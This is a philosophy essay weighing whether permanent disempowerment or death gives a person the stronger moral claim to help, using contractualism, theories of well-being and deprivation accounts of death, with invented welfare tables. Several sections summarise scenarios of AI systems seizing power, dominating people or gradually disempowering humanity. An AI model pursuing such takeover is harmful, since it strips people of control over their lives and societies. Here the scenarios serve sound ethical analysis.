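# Permanent Disempowerment and Death: Which Gives a Person the Stronger Claim?

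## Personal claims and the forms of permanent disempowerment

People are permanently disempowered when they stay alive but lose control over their own lives, or any say in how their society runs, with no realistic way to regain it. Writers on catastrophic risk often list permanent disempowerment next to human extinction. It also raises a smaller question in moral philosophy about what one person can ask of others. Suppose an agent can prevent one person's death or another person's lifelong subjugation, but not both. Both people are strangers to her, neither is to blame for the danger, and whichever one she does not help will certainly suffer the loss. She could decide by asking which of them has the stronger claim to her help.

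A person has a claim when what she herself stands to lose gives others a moral reason to act, or not to act, in a certain way. A "complaint" is the same thing from the point of view of the person who loses out. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, says that someone has a claim or complaint when her well-being depends on which of the available options the agent picks. A claim in this sense is less than a right. Both people in the example have a claim, and the agent cannot meet both.

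### What makes a claim strong

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, holds that the strength of a person's claim to help depends on how much she would gain from it, or equivalently lose without it, and on how badly off she would be without it. A gain of a given size counts for more when it goes to someone who would otherwise be worse off. Neither factor always outweighs the other, so a large gain to someone moderately well off can ground a stronger claim than a small gain to someone badly off. In a choice between death and subjugation, the two factors may well favour different people. Someone who dies at forty after a happy life loses the rest of her life, while someone who lives on in subjugation may lose less but spend decades very badly off.

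The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes two cases that the British philosopher Derek Parfit used to show why how badly off a person is matters in its own right. In the first, a person called Blue faces 100 days of pain and many other people face 10 days each. An agent can spare Blue all her days or spare the others theirs. Parfit thought most people would help Blue even when the others' days add up to more than hers. In the second, everyone, including Blue, faces 100 days, and the agent can spare Blue all 100 or spare everyone 10. Here, favouring Blue seemed to Parfit clearly wrong. The others would gain ten days of relief in either case, but in the second they would be much worse off without it. Parfit suggested that people have stronger claims the worse off they are.

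Lange (2016), in *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?*, compares two ways of judging how badly off a person is. Restricted prioritarians look at her absolute level of well-being and ignore how other people fare. Defenders of the competing claims view look at her level relative to people whose interests conflict with hers. Lange prefers a modified form of the competing claims view and argues for it with an example about twins. A parent will have either Anne and Betty or Chloe and Daisy, with equal probability, and must decide beforehand where to live. Moving to the coast would raise Anne's well-being from 0.5 to 0.7, and moving to the countryside would do the same for Chloe. Betty would stay at 0.2 in either place, and Daisy would be in full health, at 1. A restricted prioritarian would be indifferent between the two moves. Lange thinks the parent should help Chloe, because Chloe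 would be worse off than her sister, while Anne would be better off than hers.

The two views will usually agree when only two people's claims are being compared, but they could disagree about how the spread of disempowerment affects a claim. Someone subjugated in an otherwise free society is worse off than her neighbours, unlike someone who loses power along with everybody else. If relative position matters in the way Lange thinks, this somewhat strengthens the lone victim's claim.

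The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers another way to assess the strength of a claim. On his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it conflicts with the set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and a person may object to a principle because of the burdens that she herself would bear under it. Scanlon identifies these burdens by generic reasons, "reasons that we can see that people have in virtue of their situation", rather than by her individual tastes. Suikkanen's examples in *Contractualism* include physical harm, poverty, ill health, and the inability to be autonomous or to make free choices. A disempowered person therefore has a recognised kind of objection that does not depend on how she feels.

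Her objection may also be stronger than her loss of well-being alone would justify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon allows objections on grounds other than well-being. A person can object to a principle that assigns burdens by race, even if a lottery would have given someone the same burden, because assigning burdens by race fails to respect her status as a person. Someone who lives under another's rule could object on similar grounds.

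Generic reasons may give people a claim against losing power even if they do not mind losing it. *Generic Moral Grounding* (2020) describes a snooper who secretly reads a stranger's teenage diary and finds only each day's weather. The snooper has wronged the diary's owner, though the owner has suffered no setback. A citizen who never votes, and never wants to, might similarly have a claim against losing the vote. On the article's account, the reasons for protecting the vote would apply to her too, because everyone in a given position has an interest in what people in that position typically care about, whether or not they care about it themselves. The article says this gives expression to the importance of autonomy. If that is right, the indifferent citizen has a claim, though not necessarily one as strong as that of someone who minds.

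### When one claim settles the matter

How two individual claims rank matters most to people who refuse to add up small losses across people. In a well-known example from Scanlon, equipment in a transmitter room falls on Jones's arm during the World Cup final and gives him agonising shocks. Rescuers can free him only by cutting the broadcast for fifteen minutes, which would spoil the match for millions. A utilitarian who adds up the viewers' lost enjoyment may have to leave Jones where he is. Scanlon instead compares Jones's objection with each viewer's separately and finds Jones's stronger each time.

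Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, calls the strict form of this view Anti-Aggregation. It holds that the agent should satisfy the strongest claim, however many people hold weaker ones. For someone who accepts it, the comparison between one death and one subjugation also settles cases involving many people. If the claim against death is even slightly stronger, the agent should save one person from death rather than a thousand others from lifelong subjugation. If the claim against subjugation is slightly stronger, she should save one person from subjugation rather than a thousand others from death.

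Many philosophers hold that numbers count only among claims that are close enough in strength to the strongest competing claim, and most people who have thought about such cases seem to agree. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) writes that many believe an agent should save a large number of people from permanent confinement to bed rather than save one person from death. Voorhoeve also reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% thought that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving one young adult's life, but that preventing any number of mild headaches could not. Another 31% thought that no number of either could. The sample is far from representative.

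Voorhoeve tests whether a weaker claim is "close enough" to a stranger's stronger one by asking whether the person who holds it, showing as much concern for herself as morality permits, could put her own claim first. A man may permissibly use his own resources to avoid paraplegia rather than to cure a stranger's terminal illness, but he may not do so to avoid a headache. Lifelong subjugation plausibly passes the test, since few would condemn a person who used her only means of escape on herself when it could have saved a stranger's life. This suggests that the claim to avoid subjugation is close in strength to the claim to avoid death, but it does not show which is stronger.

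The opening example also simplifies by making both losses certain. Curran describes a philanthropist who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe for each of 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives in expectation. But it would improve each person's prospects only slightly, so each would have only a tiny claim on a view that weighs prospects person by person. The same discount would apply to disempowerment, so a claim against a remote chance of it could be weak even if disempowerment were worse than death.

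### Above, beside and below

A claim against permanent disempowerment may be stronger than a claim against death, weaker than it, or as strong as it. If it is stronger, the agent in the example should prevent the subjugation. If it is weaker, she should prevent the death.

"Beside" covers both exact equality and cases in which neither claim is clearly the stronger. To see the difference, suppose that saving the first person's life would also cure her hay fever. If the two claims were exactly equal before, and if so small a benefit may count at all, the cure should make her claim the stronger. If they were only roughly comparable, it may not, and the agent could still reasonably help either person.

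Scanlon's theory allows for this middle ranking. According to Suikkanen, Scanlon sorts harms into "broad categories of moral seriousness", so blindness and paralysis could share a category with death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument about two people, one facing a century of agony and the other a century less a day. A contractualist might hold that their objections are equally strong, because the strength of an objection need not match the size of the loss exactly. Utilitarians answer that a day of agony is an enormous burden, however many such days came before it. The same dispute can arise over disempowerment, because two losses may both be so grave that ranking them seems pedantic, and one may still be much larger than the other.

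Nor does one ranking have to hold for every kind of disempowerment. The word covers conditions that have little in common from the inside.

### Three forms of disempowerment

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. He discusses what would happen to people if AI systems seized power, but the distinctions draw on older work about power and apply equally to human rulers.

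*Domination* means living under illegitimate power. One person has power over another when she can get the other to do things he would not otherwise do. Such power can be harmless. A good basketball coach, for example, decides who trains and who plays, but with the team's consent and for the players' benefit. Power becomes domination when it is illegitimate, for instance when its holder can use it without regard to the interests of the people under it. AI systems that forced people to work for them would dominate those people. On a view that Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, merely being able to force them would be enough, just as a slave is under his master's power even if the master never interferes.

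*Incapacitation* means losing the capacity to build a good life: to get food and shelter, form friendships and do things that seem worth doing. This can happen without anyone giving people orders. If AI systems with unlimited demand for resources took nearly all land, energy and raw materials for their own projects, people could be left unable to live decently.

*Disenfranchisement* means that humans lose their influence over the course of civilisation. In one of Bales's examples, humanity keeps control of most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People on Earth might flourish and govern themselves, but they would have no say in how civilisation develops beyond Earth.

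These conditions can occur separately. An AI system could gain power over people by growing rich and employing them, and if the jobs were good, their daily lives might stay the same or even improve. People on the self-governing Earth need not take orders from anyone. Bales mostly sets aside how bad each form would be, and he leaves it partly open whether the people on that Earth count as disempowered, because he thinks the answer depends on whether their situation is undesirable. The comparison with death depends on how bad each form would be.

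### Futures in which people survive without power

Slavery and dictatorship are reason enough to compare disempowerment with death. Recent work on AI adds futures in which everyone might lose power at once and permanently. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen without a coup. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today largely because they cannot run without human work and thought, and that this reliance fades as AI replaces both. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. As people lose influence in one area, they become less able to protect it in the others, until the loss is effectively irreversible.

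Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two economic outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth and may even grow richer, but they control a shrinking share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Prosperity is also compatible with permanent human disempowerment as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define it in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They allow that large and healthy populations could live in this condition indefinitely. On their definition, humanity loses both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and every realistic means of regaining it. Handing decisions to machines is not enough so long as people can still challenge those decisions and revise the arrangement. A long period without influence does not prove that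 the loss is permanent, because that requires separate evidence that people can no longer regain influence. How much worse permanence makes the loss is a further question.

Humans as well as machines could permanently disempower most people, for example through a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that extreme concentration of power deserves attention alongside AI takeover. The likelihood of these outcomes is disputed. Bales calls the existing arguments for the most radical kinds of disempowerment speculative, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. These forecasts do not affect the strength of a person's claim against a loss that is certain to happen.

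The answer depends on whose loss is in question. Kulveit and colleagues write that relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell below its present level. Others class permanent disempowerment alongside extinction as an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. These are judgments about what the species loses. No individual ever stood to gain the Milky Way, and each had at most one voice among billions in deciding what to do with it. On Scanlon's view, each person objects to a principle on her own behalf, so the impersonal goodness or badness of an outcome gives nobody a ground for rejecting one.

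The same restriction limits the claim against death. If everyone dies, humanity loses all its future generations, but each woman who dies has a claim based only on the loss of her own life. Two disasters that seem equally final for the species can therefore differ greatly in how bad they are for the people in them. Someone could think the galaxy-wide loss is immense and still think the comfortable person on Earth has a modest claim.

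### The ward, the subject and the captive

The word "disempowerment" can cause confusion because it covers very different lives. One commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* objected that it describes both a world in which humans receive less than 1% of world income but live well and one in which they are poor and oppressed forever. The commenter thought the first world acceptable and the second much worse. This report uses three invented people to keep such cases apart.

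The ward is comfortable and chooses her friends, her work and how to spend her day, but she has no say in how society runs and never will. The subject has enough to eat and a decent home, but other people or machines rule her. They can direct where she lives and what she does, and she cannot hold them to account. The captive can no longer make anything good of her life, and her remaining years contain more bad than good. The three correspond roughly to disenfranchisement, domination and incapacitation, though real cases mix them. The subject has no more say in society than the ward does, and a person could be seriously incapacitated without being as badly off as the captive.

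Each of the three is 40 years old and has 40 years left. The person who faces death is also 40, and if the agent saves her, she will live another 40 years in freedom. The table shows how valuable one year of each life is to the person who lives it.

| Life | What she has | What she lacks | Units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free person | Control of her own life and a say in society | | 10 |
| Ward | Comfort and control of her daily life | Any say in society | 7 |
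| Subject | Food, housing and safety | Any say, and control of her own life | 4 |
| Captive | Survival | The capacity to build a good life | −2 |

A year at zero on this scale is neither good nor bad for the person living it. A year at 4 is much worse than a free year but still worth having, and a year at −2 is worse for the captive than no year. Equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in how good a year is, so the gap between the free person and the ward is the same size as the gap between the ward and the subject.

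The numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the worth of a year of subjection. Readers can substitute their own, such as 1 for the subject or 9 for the ward. The numbers illustrate which theories of death's badness rank each of these people above, equal to or below the person who dies, and how much that ranking depends on where a life falls on the scale. They leave out any part of a complaint that is not about well-being, such as Scanlon's objection to the way a principle treats someone. The ward's 7 is perhaps the most open to challenge, because it depends on the assumption that comfort does not fully make up for lost power.

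## What a comfortable person loses by losing power

In the table, the ward loses an estimated 3 units a year and the subject loses 6. The accuracy of those estimates depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Most philosophers defend one of three answers. Hedonists think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. Desire theorists think that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and autonomy (running one's own life), are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

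These theorists disagree most sharply about people who do not mind what they have lost. The usual example is a contented slave whose master treats her well and who does not want to leave.

### Three theories of well-being

For a hedonist, a slave who is as happy as a free person has lost nothing. Likewise, if the ward enjoys her days as much as she would have with a say in society, her year is worth 10 and not 7. Hedonists can still think that slavery is usually harmful, since most slaves have suffered terribly, and people can feel the effects of power even when its holder is kind. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) considers a future in which people live alongside an AI that is far more intelligent than they are but well disposed towards them. He expects that they would pander to it as pets do to their owners, might live in fear that their luck would run out, and would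 find it harder to make plans while worrying about how it would respond. A hedonist can count these effects against the ward's life, but only if she feels them.

The standard objection to hedonism is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine stimulates a person's brain to give her any experiences she likes. She might believe she is writing a great novel or leading a parliament while she floats in a tank. Nozick thought people would have good reason not to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not merely have the experience of doing them. If he is right, a person in the machine is missing something, however happy she is.

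The example gives only limited support to the claim that the ward is badly off, because someone who plugs in gives up real friends, real achievements and contact with the world, while the ward keeps most of these. A person could refuse the machine for the sake of her friends and still think that a vote would add little to her life. She might also refuse because she is attached to the life she already has. The example gives people a reason to doubt that only experience matters, but it doesn't show whether the ward's year is worth 7 or 9.5.

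Desire theorists can easily explain what is wrong with the machine, since a woman who wants to lead a parliament does not get what she wants by seeming to lead one. Wendell O'Brien describes the simplest version of their theory, which counts all of a person's actual desires. In the best life for her, she has many strong desires and satisfies as many of them as possible. Other versions exclude some desires, such as antisocial ones.

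On the simplest version, the ward's loss depends on how much she cares about politics. If she longs to help govern her society, she loses something even when she isn't thinking about it, but if she has never cared, she loses only what her influence might have got her. The subject probably loses more, because most people have strong wishes about where they live and what they do all day, and her rulers can thwart those.

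A contented slave who wants nothing that her master forbids has no frustrated desires. She may still be worse off than a free person on O'Brien's description, which rates a life partly by how many strong desires the person has and satisfies. Someone who has stopped wanting most things has few desires left to satisfy. A desire theorist could also count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed. A slave who is content because she has never heard of anyone being free might then have lost a good deal.

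Objective-list theorists can say directly that the contented slave's life is worse because she lacks autonomy. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists central human capabilities, including health, friendship, play and the ability to take part effectively in political choices. Nussbaum holds that a large amount of one capability cannot make up for the lack of another, so by her standard no amount of comfort would fully compensate the ward. But she drew up the list to say what a just society owes its members, not to measure how well each life goes. Two people could both accept that political participation is good in itself while one puts the ward at 9 and the other at 3.

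### Is freedom only a means?

Some philosophers value freedom only for what it leads to. The British utilitarian R. M. Hare defended such a view in "What Is Wrong with Slavery" (1979). *Slaves and Citizens* (1985) summarises his example of two imaginary islands. On Juba, a benevolent elite manages slave plantations for the good of all and uses no cruel punishments. The people of neighbouring Camaica are free but poor, and regularly apply to become slaves on Juba. Hare argued that in these circumstances it could be right not to abolish slavery. He thought them very unlikely, because real masters would probably not treat slaves humanely, and owning slaves would gradually corrupt their moral judgement. For Hare, slavery is wrong because in practice it generally increases misery, not because it violates fundamental rights.

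The Camaicans' choice does not show that freedom is worthless in itself. Because they can have enough food only as slaves, they could value freedom highly and still choose slavery. Suppose that freedom adds 3 units of value to any year of life. If a hungry free year is worth 2 and a well-fed year of slavery is worth 4, the Camaicans would do better on Juba, even though a well-fed free year would be worth 7 and a hungry year of slavery −1. To show that freedom has no value in itself, Hare would need a case in which people did not care whether they were free when their food, safety and companionship would be the same either way.

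Sneddon (2001), in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, also treats freedom as a means, but to autonomy rather than happiness. He distinguishes two senses of autonomy. *Shallow autonomy* is acting on desires that one wants to have, as when someone has a coffee and is content to be a person who wants coffee. *Deep autonomy* is ruling one's own life by considering which desires are worth having and which values to live by, and acting on the answers. A patient who thinks carefully and then leaves her treatment to a doctor gives up some choices but still rules her life. A person who freely sells herself into slavery exercises only shallow autonomy, and in doing so tries to give up her right to deep autonomy.

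On this account, the ward has lost much less than the subject. The ward can reflect on how to live and carry out most of what she decides, though not plans to change her society. The subject can also reflect freely, but her rulers can override any plan she makes.

Sneddon objects to slavery mainly because it is unjust. Slave and owner have the same capacity for self-rule, so a law that gives only one of them the right to exercise it treats equals unequally. This is true even if the slave is content, because her right comes from her capacities, not from her wanting it. Sneddon adds that freeing a dying slave is deeply respectful, although it can hardly change how the slave's life goes. If so, the yearly figures leave out part of a slave's complaint, as they do Scanlon's objection about status.

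### Life under a kind master

Pettit, whose account of domination Bales draws on, thinks that living at another's mercy is a loss of freedom even when nothing bad comes of it. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, borrows Isaiah Berlin's metaphor of options as doors. Berlin thought that a choice is free if other people leave all the doors open, including those the person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the doors whenever he likes. Even if they are all open, the person can go where she wants only because the doorkeeper lets her, so Pettit thinks the doorkeeper is ultimately in charge. The Roman slave with a kindly master was in this position, as is a wife whose husband has legal powers that she lacks, or a worker whose employer can fire her at will, however considerate the husband or employer may be.

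Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people are free if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. This does not require removing every power that others have over them, which would be impossible. Above all, they need to be secure in their basic liberties, such as speech, association, movement and choice of work.

Whether the ward passes this test depends on what the people or machines that run her society could do to her. If they could take away her home, her work or her friends at will, and nobody could stop them, she has a kindly master. But she might lack influence without having a master. Bales mentions a world that AI has made so complex that humans struggle to understand or shape it. If nobody controls that world, perhaps nobody dominates the people in it, because domination as Pettit defines it requires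 another agent who can interfere. The ward could still complain that she has no say, but she would need an argument that doesn't rely on domination.

She also doesn't have to know that she has a master. Pettit (2026) defends this claim in *Domination and Subordination* against the political philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks subordination, or standing below another person in a hierarchy, is the more serious complaint. On Kolodny's account, subordination exists only if the people involved register the difference in power, and only individual human beings can be someone's superiors. A ward who never noticed her position, or who lived under machines alone, would therefore not be subordinate to anyone, but Pettit thinks she could still be dominated. A woman who learns years later that someone had the power to interfere in her basic liberties will recognise that she was not fully free at the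 time.

Kolodny also objects that people who worry about domination are worrying about things that may never happen. Pettit replies by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. Some stranger might one day gain power over the ward, and she should worry about this only as much as it is likely. Her present rulers can already interfere with her whenever they choose. She should worry about that in proportion to its likelihood too, but she also has reason to be concerned that they have this power now, even if they will almost certainly never use it.

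Sparrow applies the argument to friendly AI. He writes that pets with kind owners are still pets, and that people who survived only because a machine wished them well would be unfree for the same reason. Luck (2024) answers in *Freedom, AI and God* that the argument would also give people a reason to hope that God does not exist, since even a perfectly good God could interfere in their lives and they could do nothing about it. Luck thinks that domination by the right kind of agent might not be bad. Parents have this kind of power over their children, and children would probably be worse off without it.

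Luck also compares two futures in which a friendly AI gives people great wealth and they become so decadent that they set out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. They succeed in the first future, where the AI cannot act against human interests, but in the second it can, and it stops them. Luck prefers the second, as most people would, but admits that it is not better for humanity's interests at the time. The example therefore shows that domination can be justified overall, but it does not show that the people under it lose nothing. His example of parents is closer to what he needs, though he acknowledges that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not.

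Pettit could be right about freedom without the ward's life going much worse. He treats freedom as distinct from happiness and allows that it may not be the only value. A contented slave could be entirely unfree and still have a fairly good life. Taking 3 units off the ward's year because of domination would require two further claims, that unfreedom makes a life worse in itself and that it makes it worse by that much. Pettit's examples make the first claim plausible but give little support for the second.

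### Before and after she adjusts

The contented slave may be content only because she has given up. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to a person's limited options. Jon Elster's book on the subject, *Sour Grapes* (1983), is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster objected to judging the fox's loss by his present wants, which would imply that he loses nothing by going without. The fox dislikes the grapes only because he cannot have them, so his dislike is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

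The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about poverty. People who face lasting deprivation often learn to want little and enjoy small comforts, so their happiness and desires understate how badly off they are. Sen cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although the widows were, if anything, more deprived. Nussbaum describes Indian women who had accepted violent husbands or unequal pay as normal.

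Suppose the ward would rate a year without power at 5 before she loses it, and at 9 after ten years without it. Her claim is much stronger if 5 is the correct rating.

One reason to use the earlier figure is that the loss itself produced the later one. If the adapted view settled the matter, rulers could weaken their victims' claims by manipulating their minds. Berlin made a related objection to the view that a person is free as long as she can do what she prefers. As Pettit explains, that view implies that a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. The objection is decisive about freedom, since the prisoner is still locked up, but weaker about well-being, because a prisoner who has come to like his days may be better off than one who spends them longing to leave.

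The main reason to use the later figure is that the adapted ward has lived both with power and without it, while her earlier self was guessing. She may also have adjusted by finding new things to care about, as many people do after becoming severely disabled. It looks paternalistic to tell her that her life is going badly and that her opinion does not count because of how she came to hold it. The economist John Harsanyi held that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for her. Critics of the idea of adaptive preferences add that outsiders tend to apply it to poor and oppressed people, whose opinions have often been ignored already.

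The charge of paternalism is strongest against someone who wants to change the ward's life against her will. It is weaker against an agent deciding whether to save her from losing power in the first place, because she has not yet adapted to the loss and wants to be saved. Overruling her because she would get used to the loss would itself be paternalistic. Her probable later contentment is still evidence about how her years would go, much as a doctor's prognosis would be.

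How much that evidence counts should depend on how she would become content. If she would fill the time she once spent on politics with friends and music, then 9 may be about right, since she has gained something. If she would merely stop thinking about what she could not have, the figure should stay closer to 5. We could tell these cases apart by offering her the power back and seeing whether she took it, but nobody can make that offer when the loss is permanent.

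### Relative power and goodwill

Some people think the ward has lost little. In a January 2025 online comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett argued that people can lose relative power without becoming worse off. The aristocracy lost much of its influence in the industrial revolution, he wrote, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, because the economy was growing and others' gains did not have to come at their expense. He argued that humans and AI systems with different goals could likewise both gain from peaceful trade.

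Barnett is right that a smaller share of power can go with a better life, and this is a good reason not to place the ward much lower because of her relative position alone. But she goes from equality to having no say at all, whereas the aristocrats in his example moved from privilege towards equality and could still own land, go to court and take part in politics.

A commenter asked in reply what humans would have to trade if machines did nearly everything better, and what the law would be worth to people with so little power. Barnett answered that humans could keep their property and live on their investments, as retired people do now. He added that everyone already depends on the law for protection from the rest of society, which could easily overpower any one person, but that few people live in fear of this. A commenter also objected that chimpanzees could never have kept humans out of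 their habitat by setting up a legal system.

Pettit's distinction between two kinds of possibility also counts against Barnett's comparison. The rest of society is not normally a single agent. Other people might all combine against someone, but until they do, nobody can interfere with her at will. A ruling AI system, or a group of them acting together, would be an agent that could. Barnett's comparison works better if power is spread among many AI systems that check one another and have their own reasons to uphold the law.

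If power is not spread in this way, the ward's comfort depends on her rulers' goodwill. Citizens can normally rely on more than that because, as Sparrow points out, they can overthrow their government as a last resort. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives the example of independent central banks, which people can tolerate partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate and sometimes do. A formal right to overrule a much more capable AI system would be of little use to people who could not exercise it in practice.

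Another defence of giving up power is that whatever receives it might use it better. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that AI systems with the right aims could increase people's effective control over what happens. People would then be like Sneddon's patient, who serves her own plans by leaving decisions to her doctor. But unlike the ward, the patient can change her mind or find another doctor.

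### What would bring the ward close to zero

These arguments could justify a figure somewhat above or below 7 for the ward's year, but a figure close to zero would require something much stronger to be true.

A hedonist could put her there only if she felt wretched, and then she would no longer be the comfortable person in the example. A desire theorist could put her there if nearly everything she wanted depended on having a say in society. This might be true of a lifelong revolutionary, but few people are like that.

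Her insecurity could also lower the figure. Suppose she would live like the captive, at −2 a year, if her rulers' goodwill failed. If the chance of her living that way in a given year is *p*, the expected value of the year is 7(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 7 − 9*p*. A 10% chance lowers it only to 6.1. It reaches zero when *p* is 7/9, or about 78%, but a person that likely to live like a captive is not a good example of a comfortable person.

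An objective-list theorist could claim that having a say in society is so valuable that losing it outweighs nearly all the ward's other goods. Or she could treat having a say as a condition on the value of those goods, so that friendship, work and pleasure are worth little to anyone who lacks it. The first view is hard to defend because the ward still has so much else. The second has some appeal for people who have lost control of everything. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, writes that people who handed all their choices to AI would be physically alive but living "something less" than a dignified and humane life. But the ward still makes most of her own choices.

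Even a condition of this kind would at most leave her with no autonomy, as death would. Pain makes a life worse than one without pleasure, but autonomy does not seem to have a similar opposite that would make a life worse than one without autonomy. Sneddon quotes Richard Doerflinger, an opponent of assisted suicide, who thought it inconsistent to prize freedom and also claim that "a slave is worse off than a corpse", since the slave has at least a little freedom.

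Sparrow calls life as an AI's pet dystopian but allows that people might in some circumstances have reason to accept it. Most people who have ever lived had no real say in how their societies were run. Anyone who thinks a worthwhile life requires political power has to conclude that these people's friendships, work and children were worth almost nothing to them.

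## Death measured by the life it takes away

The yearly figures suggest how much a person loses when she loses power. To rank her claim against a claim to be saved from death, we also need to know how much a person loses by dying. The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought she loses nothing.

### Is death nothing to us?

In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus argues that all good and evil consist in sensation, and that the dead feel nothing. He adds that there is no moment at which death harms a person, because it has not come while she exists, and she no longer exists once it comes.

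If he is right, any subjugation that a person feels is worse for her than death. Suppose the ward enjoys almost everything about her life but feels a pang of resentment whenever she remembers that she once had a vote. On his view, she is slightly worse off, while a woman who dies at 40 has lost nothing. The agent in the opening example would have to spare the ward her resentment and let the other woman die.

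A ward who feels no resentment is a harder case, because the argument from sensation and the argument from timing lead to different conclusions about her. McMahan (1988), in *Death and the Value of Life*, shows the difference with a story about a man on holiday on a remote island. His life's work collapses at home on Friday. The news would reach him on Monday, but a shark kills him on Sunday. If something is bad for a person only when he experiences it as bad, the collapse was no misfortune for him. If he only has to exist when it happens, it may have been a terrible one. By the same reasoning, under the argument from sensation, neither the contented ward nor the dead woman has lost anything, so neither has the stronger complaint. Under the argument from timing, even the contented ward has lost something, so she has more to complain of than the dead woman.

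Most people would take these rankings as a sign that Epicurus made a mistake. McMahan thinks the argument from timing generalises too far. Nobody can have a toothache without existing, but death is an obvious exception to the rule that a person must exist to suffer a misfortune. People object to death because they will not exist when they could have been enjoying life.

In *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, Broome explains the mistake without relying on that conviction. He accepts that there is no time at which death harms a person and, for the sake of argument, that only sensations are good or bad. But to harm someone is to make her life worse than it would otherwise have been, and we judge that by comparing whole lives. In Broome's example, a publisher cuts the last chapter from a book. The book loses six thousand words, though no remaining page loses any. Death can likewise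 make a life worse by shortening it, without making any moment in it worse.

An Epicurean could also keep his view of death and give up the ranking. McMahan points out that continuing to live can be good for a person even if dying would not be bad for her. Rescuing a woman of 40 gives her forty good years. If her claim to help depends on what the help would give her, it is as strong as it would be if death were a great evil.

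### The deprivation account

Most philosophers who reject Epicurus's conclusion think death is bad because of what it takes away. In *Death*, Nagel (1970) defends this view with an example of a loss "whose severity approaches that of death". A brain injury reduces an intelligent man to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies the few desires he has left, and he doesn't mind his condition. Nagel thinks the injury is still a catastrophe for him, as we can see by comparing him with the person he was and the person he could have been by now. Nagel argues that death is bad for the same reason, and that we should not be troubled if we cannot say when the dead man suffers his misfortune.

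Nagel's patient is also an extreme case of disempowerment, since he is alive and comfortable but controls almost nothing. On this approach, he and someone who dies suffer the same kind of loss, so we can ask whose is larger.

Harry Silverstein objected that nobody can compare the value of being alive with the value of being dead, because being dead has no value for anyone, not even zero. Fred Feldman replied that the comparison is between two lives. Wareham, in *Deprivation and the See-saw of Death*, illustrates the reply with a man called Hansel, whose life contains 70 units of good when he dies and would have contained 100 if he had lived on. His death deprives him of 30 units, and we can calculate this without assigning any value to the time he is dead. This life comparative account measures how bad a death is by subtracting the value of the shorter life from the value of the longer one.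 Bradley (2007), in *How Bad Is Death?*, writes that the deprivation account might be considered the received view.

The bad years that death takes away count as well as the good ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), Hilda dies at 25 after a life worth 250 units. If she had lived, she would have had 25 more years worth another 250 and then five years of suffering worth −50. Her whole life would have been worth 450, so dying at 25 leaves her 200 units worse off. If all thirty remaining years would have been agony, dying would have been good for her.

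A woman who dies loses the rest of her life, which would have been finite in length and contained a finite amount of good, so a survivor's loss could be as large or larger. Some people may feel that death must be worse than anything that can happen to a survivor, because the dead lose everything, but Broome thinks this is a confusion. Admiral Nelson lost his right arm at Tenerife and lived on without it, but he did not lose his left arm when he died at Trafalgar, because afterwards there was no Nelson to be without one. Likewise, a dead woman has not been left with nothing, because she no longer exists.

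### Comparing the two losses

Let *P* be the value of a person's life so far, *F* the value of her future if she stays free, and *S* the value of her future if she is subjugated. If she stays free, her whole life is worth *P* + *F*.

If she dies now, her life is worth *P*, so she loses *F*. If she is subjugated, her life is worth *P* + *S*, so she loses *F* − *S*. The difference between the two losses is *F* − (*F* − *S*) = *S*.

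Death and subjugation both take away a person's free future, but subjugation leaves her with a subjugated one. Her loss from death therefore exceeds her loss from subjugation by exactly the value that subjugated life would have for her. Death is the greater loss if that value is positive, subjugation is the greater loss if it is negative, and the two are equal only if it is zero.

With 40 years ahead of each person, the yearly figures give these totals:

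| What happens at 40 | Free future lost | Future in its place | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 400 | None | 400 |
| Becoming a ward | 400 | 280 | 120 |
| Becoming a subject | 400 | 160 | 240 |
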